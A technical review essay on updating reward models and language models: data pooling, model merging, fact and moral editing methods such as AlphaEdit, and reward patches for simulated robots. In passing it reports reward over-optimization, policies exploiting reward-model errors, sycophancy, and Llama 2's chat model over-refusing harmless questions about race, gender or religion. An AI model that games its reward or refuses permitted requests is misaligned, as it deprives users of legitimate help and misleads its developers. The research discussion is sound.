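The reward models did only a little better than chance on most batches they had not yet trained on, so most of them contained something new to learn. Yet from one version to the next, accuracy on an earlier batch never fell by more than one percentage point. In conversations that annotators held with the characters, the largest such drop was two points. This setup is closer to that of a developer adding new material to a tested reward model. However, Meta reports no version trained on the latest batch alone, so the results don't show how much pooling contributed.

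They attribute the lack of conflict between batches to their annotation guidelines, which they changed as little as possible. When the twelfth version of the chatbot overused emojis, they adjusted both the guidelines and the mix of training data. They also targeted a single defect in the reward model, which favored English answers to users writing in Hindi. After they collected extra preference pairs and added examples to the chatbot's training data, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. The paper does not separately report how this correction affected other behavior.

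The twelfth version also shows that pooling doesn't prevent over-optimization. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, users' engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

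Pooling requires more training with each round. If all batches are the same size, ten rounds of pooled training process 55 batches, compared with 10 for training on only the latest data. This hardly mattered in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, because the pooled reward model needed about 625 training steps in the fourth round instead of 156, while the chatbot needed 6,000. For a company with millions of preference pairs, checking old labels against new guidelines may well cost more than the extra training.

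### The rhymes that Llama 2 lost

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early case of a policy losing a skill because of its own training data. Meta trained five successive versions of a chatbot. For each prompt, the developers sampled several answers from the latest version, used a reward model to select the best, and trained the next version to imitate it.

The third version was trained only on samples from the second. It improved overall but became worse at writing rhyming lines, which the developers noticed by reading its poems. From then on, they also trained on the best samples from all earlier rounds, a form of replay. They write that this solved the problem but give no figures, so the evidence is anecdotal.

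According to the paper, each new version started again from the base model, so the loss of rhyming probably didn't come from overwriting an ability inherited through the second version's weights. More likely, the selected samples contained too few good rhymes. Restarting from the base model removes a policy's learned behaviors, both good and bad, and the new policy has to relearn the good ones from the data.

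Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two goals can conflict, which makes them harder for a single model to learn. The helpfulness model ranked 63.2% of helpfulness pairs correctly, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. The gap was smaller on safety pairs, where the safety model ranked 64.5% correctly and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

Meta used only one of the two scores as the reward for each answer. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. With this design, developers can retrain the safety model without changing any helpfulness score, but retraining can still change which answers are rewarded for helpfulness. For example, if an update moved the safety score of an ordinary answer about drilling into a wall from 0.16 to 0.14, the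 answer's reward could switch from its helpfulness score to its safety score. Even without such an update, the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers on Meta's safety test, and 11% of the answers it caught were safe.

### Merging one reward model per quality

Running separate reward models takes more computing power than running one. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by merging three reward models into one. Each had learned to score one quality of Chinese legal answers: style (legal wording and sentence structure), element (the right parties, facts, statutes and decisions) or chain (the steps of the legal reasoning).

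All three started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model with weights $\theta_0$. Subtracting these weights from those of each trained model gives its update $\tau$, and the merged model adds up all three updates:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tau_{\text{style}} + \tau_{\text{element}} + \tau_{\text{chain}}.$$

Averaging the three models' weights, as in the simulation, would shrink every update to a third of its size, while adding the updates together keeps each one at full size.

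The style test measures how often a reward model prefers the reference answer to one written by a language model. For the other two qualities, the reward model picks one of five candidate answers, and the test score is the quality of that answer. The baseline is random choice for style and the average quality of the five candidates for the others.

| Reward model | Style | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
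| Baseline | 50.00 | 49.63 | 45.41 |
| Separate model for each quality | 81.75 | 66.32 | 50.46 |
| Merged model | 69.75 | 65.77 | 46.84 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 78.50 | 68.04 | 50.19 |

Merging lowered the score by 12 points for style, 3.6 for chain and only 0.6 for element. The loss was proportionally largest for chain, where the separate model had beaten the baseline by only 5 points. The merged model kept 28% of the improvement over the baseline for chain, 62% for style and 97% for element.

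Before merging, Cai and colleagues had checked whether the updates overlapped. The cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.03 on average, which means they were nearly perpendicular. But perpendicular updates can still interfere. Take two small updates to the same layer:

$$\tau_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \tau_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

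The two updates change different weights, so their similarity is zero. But for the input $(1, 1)$, each adds 1 to the layer's first output, so together they add 2. A later layer trained with only one of the updates was never trained on that value.

Interference may not explain the whole loss. The merged model gives one score for all three qualities, so it may rank an answer with better style lower because its reasoning is weaker. Adding up the scores of the three separate models would show how much of the drop comes from using a single score, but the researchers don't report that comparison. They also don't report results for a single model trained on all three sets of pairs, which would show whether pooling the data works better than merging the models.

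In the table, Skywork beat the merged model on all three qualities. Both are single models built on the same 8-billion-parameter base. Skywork had far more training data, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that a model of this size can learn all three. Developers who add a fourth quality could also keep the existing models separate and use a weighted sum of their scores.

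## Editing facts and moral judgments in language models

Pooling old preferences and merging reward models both require training on thousands of examples. Model editing is meant to change a single fact or behavior by altering a few chosen weights, often with a formula instead of a training run. Researchers have mostly tried it on question-answering language models rather than reward models. But most reward models for text are built on language models, so the same edits could work on them and cause the same kinds of damage.

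### What an edit should leave alone

Akyürek, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *DUNE*, give an example of what an edit should and should not change. If an edit teaches a model that 13 plus 62 is 75, the model should also correctly add 13 apples in one basket to 62 in another, but its estimate of how many apples weigh 100 pounds should stay the same.

Researchers usually test whether an edit works on the original question (reliability), carries over to rephrasings (generalization) and leaves unrelated answers unchanged (locality). A locality test is a small preservation set, and its result depends heavily on which questions it contains. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes the two standard sets. CounterFact consists of deliberately false edits, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tests locality by asking the same question about a closely related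 subject, such as another landmark in Paris. ZsRE uses questions outside the scope of the edit, and their answers are usually easier to preserve.

### How an edit changes a layer

Each block of a language model contains a feed-forward layer, which ends by multiplying a vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. Many researchers interpret this matrix as a store of facts. The key $k$ encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and the output $v = Wk$ is a value that leads the model to answer "Paris".

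ROME, a method from 2022, finds a layer that matters for recalling a fact and changes the value stored under its key. If $k_1$ is the key and $v_1$ the desired value, the simplified formula that Suresh and Hariharan give for the change is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k_1$ gives $v_1 - Wk_1$, so the edited weights map $k_1$ to $v_1$. Multiplying $\Delta$ by any other key $k$ gives the same difference scaled by $k_1^\top k / k_1^\top k_1$. A key of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to $k_1$ therefore receives 60% of the change, even if it is unrelated to the edited fact.

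MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It also penalizes changes on a sample of keys whose outputs should stay the same, but a large enough gain on the new facts will outweigh this penalty.

### The null-space constraint

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the penalty with a constraint. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the preserved keys and $V_0 = WK_0$ the layer's outputs on them. The method looks for directions in which no preserved key has any component. To find them, it computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ that have an eigenvalue of zero. For any such eigenvector $u$,

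$$0 = u^\top K_0K_0^\top u = \lVert K_0^\top u\rVert^2,$$

so $u$ is perpendicular to every preserved key. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $U$, the matrix $P = UU^\top$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the free directions and removes the rest. It follows that $PK_0 = U(U^\top K_0) = 0$. If developers add $\Delta P$ to the weights instead of $\Delta$, then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = V_0.$$

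The edit does not change the layer's output on any preserved key. Gradient projection protects old data only for small steps, but this protection holds for an edit of any size because the layer's last operation is a plain matrix multiplication.

Within the constraint, AlphaEdit chooses the change that minimizes

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta PK_p\rVert^2,$$

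where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new facts and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits.

A two-dimensional example shows the constraint's drawback. Suppose a layer has a single output, which should rise by 1 on the new key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The preserved key is $(1, 0)$, and the sample omits a third key, $(0, 1)$. If we ignore AlphaEdit's size penalty, the outputs change as follows.

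| Key | Change with ROME | Change with AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | 1 | 1 |
| Preserved key | 0.6 | 0 |
| Key missing from the sample | 0.8 | 1.25 |

The projection moves the change out of the protected direction and into the free direction, where it must be larger to have the same effect. As a result, the unsampled key is preserved less well than it would be with ROME.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows scores in percent. The first two score columns use CounterFact.

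| Method | New facts | Rephrased | Locality (CounterFact) | Locality (ZsRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 31.9 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 0.7 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 32.6 |

AlphaEdit is far better than the older methods, and on ZsRE it seems to do no damage. On CounterFact, where the locality questions resemble the edits, it loses more than 21 points, a drop that testing only on ZsRE would have missed.

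### Where the guarantee stops

In practice, the null space that the proof relies on hardly exists. Fang and colleagues estimated the preserved knowledge from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, far more than the number of dimensions in a layer's keys. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the sampled keys typically span every direction, which leaves no null space for edits. AlphaEdit gets around this by treating eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. Its edits therefore use directions in which the preserved keys are small but not zero, so each edit slightly changes the old outputs.

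Liu and colleagues measured how much old outputs changed over 2,000 edits to Llama 3. The change kept growing and was often larger than with MEMIT, so MEMIT's soft penalty sometimes protected old outputs better than the supposedly exact constraint. Their own method combines the penalty with the constraint and periodically recomputes the projection to cover earlier edits, and it still worked after 10,000 edits.

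Even an exact projection protects only what the sample represents, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a null space estimated from a finite sample of keys is only approximate. *Moir* (2026) reports that when the preserved keys came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, AlphaEdit reduced the scores of Qwen3, another open model, to near zero on grade-school mathematics and programming. With a different sample, both scores stayed close to their original level. The choice of sample made little difference on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, so a developer can't assume that a sample that works for one model is safe for another.

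The proof also covers only one layer's output on one key per fact. The same layer processes every other word in the prompt, and changes to its output on those words can reach later layers through attention, which passes information between words. Some models also rescale the layer's output before using it, which breaks an assumption behind the edit. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this rescaling is why AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2. After 2,000 ZsRE edits, fewer than 1% of the new answers were right, and the locality score had fallen from 12.4% to 0.5%.

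### Damage that the usual tests miss

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a single edit can ruin a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, they used ROME to apply each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of a model, then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. The unedited models scored between 37 and 68, and the researchers counted any score above 1,000 as a collapse. The model collapsed after 77 of the edits on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama 2. In most of the collapses on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the prompt began with the edit's subject, which had a common one-word name such as "Minecraft".

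One of these edits changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edited GPT-2 XL got a perfect locality score, but its perplexity was 6,275, and its score on a test of physical common sense fell from 71% to 55%, where guessing scores 50%. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto, got the worst possible locality score but left the perplexity unchanged. A locality test has only a few questions, and a broken model can still answer them correctly. Measuring perplexity on 50 sentences was enough to detect the collapses, although this coarse check would probably miss damage to one narrow skill.

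ROME's original code computed its keys inconsistently, which may explain some of the collapses. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, used a corrected version and found that single edits did little harm to unrelated answers. But it also found that the standard tests greatly exaggerated how often edits work.

Those tests give the model the correct answer word by word and check only its prediction of each next word, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked for the first woman nominated to India's upper house, gave the intended answer, "Mary Kom", and then added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics, which the standard test would have cut off. When the researchers let models write freely and had another language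 model grade the answers, the average success rate of six editing methods on a set of everyday questions fell from about 96% to 39%.

They then made 1,000 edits in a row, one at a time. Average success was 9.3%, and average locality was 21.3%. GRACE, which stores its corrections outside the original weights, raised the locality average by scoring 100%, but it almost never produced the new answers. Without it, average locality was about 4%. The study didn't include AlphaEdit, so these results don't show how a null-space constraint would have performed under the same conditions.

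### Thousands of edits in a row

Fang and colleagues reported that AlphaEdit maintained Llama 3's general abilities through 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced this result and continued to 10,000 edits. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, with most of the decline after 5,000 edits. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short texts, its score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

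The edits also damaged the model's safety behavior, even though they were all about facts. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3's score was stable for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. A locality test made of factual questions would not measure this damage.

Some of the study's other results are harder to interpret. After 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new fact to the old one only 48% to 49% of the time, which is roughly chance. But after 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 97.8%. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real, and a fault in the 5,000-edit runs seems at least as likely as a real recovery. I would put more weight on the decline in general abilities, which they tracked every 1,000 edits and which another study supports. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential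 Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tracked the directions that an edited layer amplifies most. Over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, these directions gradually rotated until they had little in common with the original ones, while performance on general language tests collapsed.

Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, although their scores for reliability, generalization and locality matched those in the original paper. A bug in the released code seems to explain part of this. Replacing the faulty function brought the unedited models close to their published scores, but the edited models remained incoherent.

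### Edits against bias

A concept in a reward model, such as "advice should be safe", is more like a value than a fact. *DUNE* was an early attempt to test edits to values. Each of its debiasing edits is a sentence explaining why it is harmful to assume, for example, that female surgeons are less competent. The test questions invite a biased answer, and the score is how often the model gives one.

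Akyürek and colleagues mostly left the models' weights unchanged. They stored the edits and inserted a matching one into the prompt, though they also fine-tuned the smaller models on all the edits. The effect varied widely, even when the researchers supplied the right edit themselves. On one set of questions, adding a warning against a stereotype reduced the share of biased answers from about half to 19% for Google's Bard, but raised it from 39% to 74% for Flan-T5-Base, a much smaller model.

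The locality questions touched on the same subjects, such as race and religion, but each had one correct answer that the edits should not have affected. Accuracy on them fell significantly with almost every technique and model. Part of the drop may come from retrieval, since some techniques inserted the closest edit even when it was irrelevant. Llama 2's chat model gave almost no biased answers, with or without edits, because it was overly cautious and refused most questions about race, gender or religion, including those with harmless factual answers.

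### Edits to moral judgments

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) changed model weights. Their benchmark has about 1,200 edits that each replace a conventional judgment with an unusual one. For example, one edit makes cheating on an exam illustrate "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They chose unusual judgments as a hard test, reasoning that a method that can make these edits should also be able to make the ones developers want.

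They tested five methods on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The table below shows three of them, with scores from 0 to 1. The last column shows the average change in probability on similar actions that the model should have kept judging the same way.

| Method | Original wording | Reworded action | Reworded verb | Change on similar actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
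| Low-rank adaptation | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |

ROME attached the new judgment to a particular phrase. When the prompt described cheating as "bending the rules during an exam", the edit usually had no effect. Ripa and Davies explain that the method computes its key from the words for the action, so different words produce a different key. By this measure, the edit left the model's judgment of cheating mostly intact.

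The reassuring figures in the last column are weak evidence of locality because they measure absolute changes in probability. A judgment that became ten times as likely, rising from 0.01% to 0.1%, would add only 0.0009. Ripa and Davies consider their own locality prompts too limited.

### Edits toward an expert's way of judging

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest anyone has come to editing a reward concept. Lin, Hirota and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 score business proposals like each of nine experts, who had rated proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. They used AlphaEdit to adapt the model to each expert with a few of that expert's ratings and a description of the expert's background.

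Editing raised the share of exact matches with the expert's score from 17.9% to 27.9% and reduced the share of errors of two points or more from 54.3% to 41.6%. Average accuracy rose from 16.1% to 21.7% with the first edit and peaked at 25.4% after six. Further edits brought no consistent gain. Low-rank adaptation did better than editing for four of the nine experts, in one case by more than 25 percentage points, and editing did slightly better for the other five.

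Surprisingly, including the experts' stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can put only part of their judgment into words, and that some of the criteria, collected after the ratings, may be rationalizations. Accuracy gains also varied with the quality being judged. They reached 26 points for technical validity but stayed below 6 for innovativeness, need and competitive advantage, which depend more on outside knowledge or values.

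The experts weren't consistent either. When they re-rated some proposals three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though the rest moved by just one point. The published percentages would fit a sample of only eight ratings, so the exact figure means little. Still, a developer who wants to preserve an evaluator's judgment needs to know how much it varies without any update. Lin and colleagues don't report whether the edits affected the model's other abilities.

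### Why a value is harder to confine than a fact

Rephrasings of a fact about the Eiffel Tower all mention the Eiffel Tower, so their keys have a lot in common. A value can apply to situations that share no words. It is also less clear how far a change to a value should extend. If cheating on an exam shows creativity, perhaps copying a friend's homework does too. *CounterMoral* counts any change in how the model judges similar actions as damage, but someone who sincerely held the new view would probably judge some of those actions differently too.

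A clear boundary would not remove the difficulty, because the shared directions that carry an edit to new situations also carry it to situations where it doesn't belong. One example is the home-repair chatbot's rule about switching off the power before any wiring work. Suppose every wiring question has a key of length 1, made up of 0.8 times a direction that all wiring questions share and 0.6 times a direction unique to that question. A developer edits the light-switch and socket questions with the smallest change that works. The table shows how much of this change other questions receive, with and without ten factual wiring questions in the preserved set.

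| Question | No protection | Ten wiring facts protected |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a light switch or socket (edited) | 100% | 100% |
| Installing a ceiling fan (rule should apply) | 78% | 16% |
| Color of the earth wire (should stay the same) | 78% | 0% |

Without protection, the edit changes the answer about the ceiling fan, as intended, but also changes the answer about the earth wire. With protection, the projection removes nearly all of the shared direction, so the rule hardly applies beyond the two edited questions. The developer could add the ceiling fan as another edit, but would then have to do the same for doorbells, thermostats and everything else the rule should cover.

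Real models may represent such rules more conveniently than this example assumes. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), Ramnauth and Scassellati taught Llama 3.1 invented rules of behavior, each with a defined condition for when it applied. With low-rank adaptation in all layers, the model followed the rules in 94% of new situations and correctly didn't apply them in 90% of cases that only looked similar. A model can therefore learn to apply a rule with a clear condition to new situations without applying it too broadly, but many values have no such condition.

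The result depended on which layers the researchers trained. Training late layers worked best for teaching the required action, with 93% accuracy compared with 88% for middle layers. But the model correctly held back only 64% of the time with late layers, compared with 86% with middle layers. Middle layers were better at this in all five models they tested. So an edit to the wrong layers could pass every test of whether a new rule works and still apply the rule where it doesn't belong.

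## Local patches on a robot's reward model

The edits to facts and moral judgments changed weights that the model also used for other answers. A developer can instead leave the learned model unchanged and correct its output only in certain regions. Malomgré and Simoens (2026) do this for simulated robots in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They add rules to a finished reward model by subtracting reward around states that break the rules. Before accepting a subtraction, they check it against a list of protected states.

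### A reward learned from demonstrations

*Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) introduces a reward model that learns from demonstrations instead of preference pairs. Each demonstration is a series of states, and each state is a list of measurements such as joint angles and speeds. Several small networks, called autoencoders, compress the state into a few numbers (the latent vector) and are trained to rebuild the original from them. Another network sets each autoencoder's weight. Because the autoencoders train only on demonstrated states, they tend to rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly.

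A fixed formula turns the rebuilding error $L$ into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$g(L) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\exp\left(-s\,\frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}\right)\right).$$

For Ant, a standard four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, $s$ is 100, $L_{\min}$ is 0.003 and $L_{\max}$ is 0.1. The reward is at its maximum of 1 for errors up to 0.003 and falls to 0.36 at an error of 0.004.

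The autoencoders also reconstruct some undemonstrated states well, so those states get a high reward. For example, a model trained on walking might reward an odd pose in which the robot stands still, and a policy could learn to hold that pose forever.

### How a patch lowers the reward

The autoencoders, which Malomgré and Simoens call the evaluator, stay frozen. A patch changes only the step from their output to the reward. Each patch $j$ belongs to one autoencoder $e$ and has a center $c_j$, a width $\sigma_j$ and a strength $\eta_j$. The center is the latent vector of a state that should earn less. If $z_e(s)$ is the latent vector of the current state $s$ and $\alpha_e(s)$ the weight of the autoencoder, all patches together produce the suppression

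$$S(s) = \min\left(1,\ \sum_e \alpha_e(s) \sum_{j \in \mathcal{P}_e} \eta_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_e(s) - c_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_e$ is the set of patches for autoencoder $e$. The new reward is the old one minus a multiple of the suppression, kept between zero and a maximum:

$$r_{\text{new}}(s) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,\,r_{\max}]}\big(r_{\text{old}}(s) - \lambda\, S(s)\big).$$

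Suppose there is one autoencoder and one patch, with a strength of 0.8 and a width of 0.5. The old reward is 0.9 everywhere nearby, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Distance from the center | Suppression | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The last row is exactly zero because the software drops any exponential term below 0.001, which happens beyond 3.72 widths from the center. The patch has no effect there, whereas a low-rank update to a reward model can change the score of any state. A developer can also restore the old reward by deleting a single patch.

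### The check on protected states

The software searches for states that earn a high reward but break a rule or lie outside the range of the demonstrations. For each one, it proposes a patch and computes how much the patch would lower the reward of every demonstrated state. If any demonstrated state would lose reward, the software narrows the patch and tries again. It rejects the patch if the width falls below a set minimum.

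The allowed loss is zero. Only the cutoff makes this practical, since an exponential never reaches zero by itself. Because each patch adds no loss, even a thousand patches leave a protected state unchanged, whereas AlphaEdit's small errors grew over thousands of edits.

The drawback is that unwanted behavior closely resembling a demonstration keeps its reward. At the setting the paper calls "tight", the minimum width is 0.2, so the software rejects any patch whose center lies within about 0.74 of a demonstrated state.

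Malomgré and Simoens had already tried such a check in *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), on a learned reward over a cube of 8,000 cells. After 12 rounds, their patches had removed the unwanted reward from all 4,927 faulty cells and left all 783 protected cells intact. The protected cells stayed intact almost automatically, because the software rejected patches that would have damaged them. Malomgré and Simoens did not train a policy on the patched reward.

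### Corrections stored beside a frozen model

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the closest precedent, a language-model editor called GRACE. GRACE keeps a list of corrections next to one layer of a frozen model. Each correction contains the layer's input for a question the model got wrong (the key), a replacement output, and a radius. When a new input falls within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE uses the stored output. Otherwise, the layer computes its output as usual.

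If a new correction lands near an old key and has the same answer, GRACE widens the old key's radius to cover both. If the answers differ, it shrinks the old radius and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 successive corrections to T5, a small question-answering model, using only 137 keys. The model scored 0.96 on the corrected questions. Its score on its original test fell from 0.72 to 0.69, compared with 0.56 after ordinary fine-tuning.

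GRACE switches a correction fully on or off, while a patch fades with distance and can only lower the reward. GRACE also has no list of protected cases and relies on the radius alone, because its designers assumed a developer might not have the original training data.

### Four rules missing from the demonstrations

Malomgré and Simoens tested their patches on a simulated four-legged robot that walks through corridors one unit wide. They wrote four rules: stay at least 0.13 units from any wall, stay near the demonstrated route, walk on the right, and keep a set distance from other robots. The demonstrations neither taught nor contradicted these rules. In them, for instance, the robot was on the right 50.6% of the time.

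The test was demanding because only two of the 23 measurements give the robot's position, while 16 describe its joints. Even so, 972 patches changed the reward largely as intended. Among the states that still earned a reward, the share too close to a wall fell from 18.9% to 6.0%. After the patches, the right side of corridors earned 5.7 times as much reward as the left.

Eight robots then learned to move through two-way traffic. The share of time in the correct lane rose from 50% to 98%, and collisions fell from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. The comparison runs used the same patches with their effect set to zero, so the difference comes from enforcing the rules rather than from another change to the reward model.

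The rules also slowed learning. For the three rules about position, stronger enforcement always slowed it more. At a strength that kept the robots in their lane 96% of the time, none of the eight runs reached 50% success, so staying in lane is poor evidence that the robots still did their job. By contrast, moderate enforcement of the rule about other robots raised final success from 82% to 90%, perhaps because robots that collide less often are easier for each other to predict.

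Malomgré and Simoens also compared patches with a runtime check, which tests the rule at every step and lowers the reward when the robot breaks it. At 0.90 collisions per robot, patches gave a task throughput of 3.83, compared with 3.63 for a graded penalty and 3.03 for an all-or-nothing penalty. The all-or-nothing penalty led to the fewest collisions, at 0.21 per robot.

Part of any difference between two trained policies is noise. When the researchers repeated 832 runs with the same code and random seeds on a different mix of processors, 443 gave different results. One setting produced 1.6 collisions per robot on one type of processor and 2.0 on another.

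### Rules that most demonstrations break

For the Ant robot, Malomgré and Simoens limited speed, body tilt and hip velocity. About 78% of the training states broke at least one limit. The robot earned 10 points for each checkpoint it crossed, even if it was breaking a limit.

| Method | Return | Time breaking any limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Patches for all three limits | 5.22 | 80.2% |
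| Narrower patches for hip velocity only | 3.30 | 70.4% |
| Runtime check, all-or-nothing | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Runtime check, graded | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The patches hardly enforced the limits, while the runtime checks did enforce them. However, the robot under the all-or-nothing check barely moved, so it could easily stay under the speed limit. If the return counts only checkpoints, that robot crossed about one checkpoint per 50 attempts, and the best robot in the table crossed one per two attempts.

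I put little weight on the rise in return from 2.89 to 5.22. Most runs stopped just short of half their planned million steps, and the paper gives no measure of spread across the five runs per method. The robots also started some attempts from demonstrated states, which made the task easier.

The limits were weakly enforced because the patches covered too few rule-breaking states and the reward for moving forward outweighed them. In a separate analysis of Ant demonstrations, the researchers applied 1,063 patches for the three limits and measured the reward directly. The average reward on rule-breaking states fell only from 0.63 to 0.54, and suppression exceeded 0.1 in just 21% of these states.

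A runtime check may be better for rules that are quick to test, such as a speed limit. Patches make more sense when each judgment needs a slow vision model or a human reviewer, because the robot can look up stored patches in under half a millisecond. All the rules in these experiments were quick to test, so that advantage remains untested.

### What the check protects

The check guarantees the reward only on the listed states, just as a locality test for a language model covers only the cases it includes. It doesn't directly guarantee the behavior of the policy that later trains on the patched reward.

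A known theorem describes which changes to a reward are always safe for the policy. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which restates the result by Ng and colleagues from 1999, the best policies stay the same if the added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a value to each state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other form is safe in every environment. A patch subtracts reward in one region without paying it back elsewhere, so it can change which policy is best. In most cases that is its purpose.

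Patches do offer a weaker guarantee, because they never raise the reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ expects, and suppose the best old policy $\pi^*$ visits only states whose reward stays the same. Then for any other policy,

$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) \le J_{\text{old}}(\pi) \le J_{\text{old}}(\pi^*) = J_{\text{new}}(\pi^*),$$

and $\pi^*$ is still the best. A real robot passes through countless states between the listed ones, though, so this holds only if the patches miss those as well. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a policy that had learned to exploit an error, since the patches are meant to remove that reward.

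Even when the best policy is still optimal, training may no longer find it. Malomgré and Simoens saw such a failure with Swimmer, a simple snake-like robot. Its return was 342 with the original reward model and 341 with one set of patches, but fell to 36 with another set that treated every state even slightly outside the demonstrated range as an error. All the settings listed in the paper allow zero loss on demonstrated states, so this second set should have passed the check too. The researchers attribute the drop to patches crowding the edge of the demonstrated range, which left the robot too little reward to learn from.

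On the main benchmark, patching produced a higher average return than the original reward model for four of the five robots. The largest gain was for Ant, from 3,974 to 4,816. But the researchers picked the best version of the patches for each robot. When they varied how strictly the search flagged errors, all five versions averaged slightly below the original for both Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. These differences are mostly within the variation between runs, so the benchmark shows that patching can leave performance intact, but not that it reliably improves it.

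Liu and colleagues used a looser check for BiasReducer, limiting only the average loss of accuracy, but they also tested trained policies. They trained each of two chatbots once with the original reward model and once with the edited version, and another language model graded the answers. With the edited version, one chatbot's quality score rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 and the other's stayed at about 4.0. Both became less wordy and less sycophantic. These results are more direct evidence about a policy than any check on the reward can give, although they cover only one reward model.

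### Close in the model, far apart in meaning

The effect of a patch depends on distance between latent vectors, but nearby vectors are not guaranteed to represent similar states. Each of Ant's autoencoders compresses 111 measurements, 27 of them active, into 10 numbers. Two states can therefore share a latent vector and still differ in a way that matters for a rule. If one of them is a protected demonstration, the check blocks any patch on the other. If neither is protected, a patch aimed at the bad state can also lower the reward of the harmless one.

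Language models provide clearer evidence of this mismatch. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) give the example of correcting a model's answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". In the models' internal representations, this prompt is often closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to its own paraphrase, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". For each of 500 corrections, they tested whether a paraphrase or an unrelated but similarly worded prompt was closer to the corrected prompt. The unrelated prompt was closer in 46% of cases for T5 and in about 10% for two larger models.

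A small radius avoids false matches but misses paraphrases. With Llama 2, GRACE left 99.7% of unrelated prompts unchanged but applied its corrections to only 0.2% of paraphrases. Rizwan and colleagues trained an extra network to pull paraphrases together and push lookalikes apart. This raised the share of paraphrases corrected to 91% but lowered the share of unrelated prompts left unchanged to 87%. Nobody seems to have tried this with a robot's reward patches, where it would require examples of states that a rule should treat alike.

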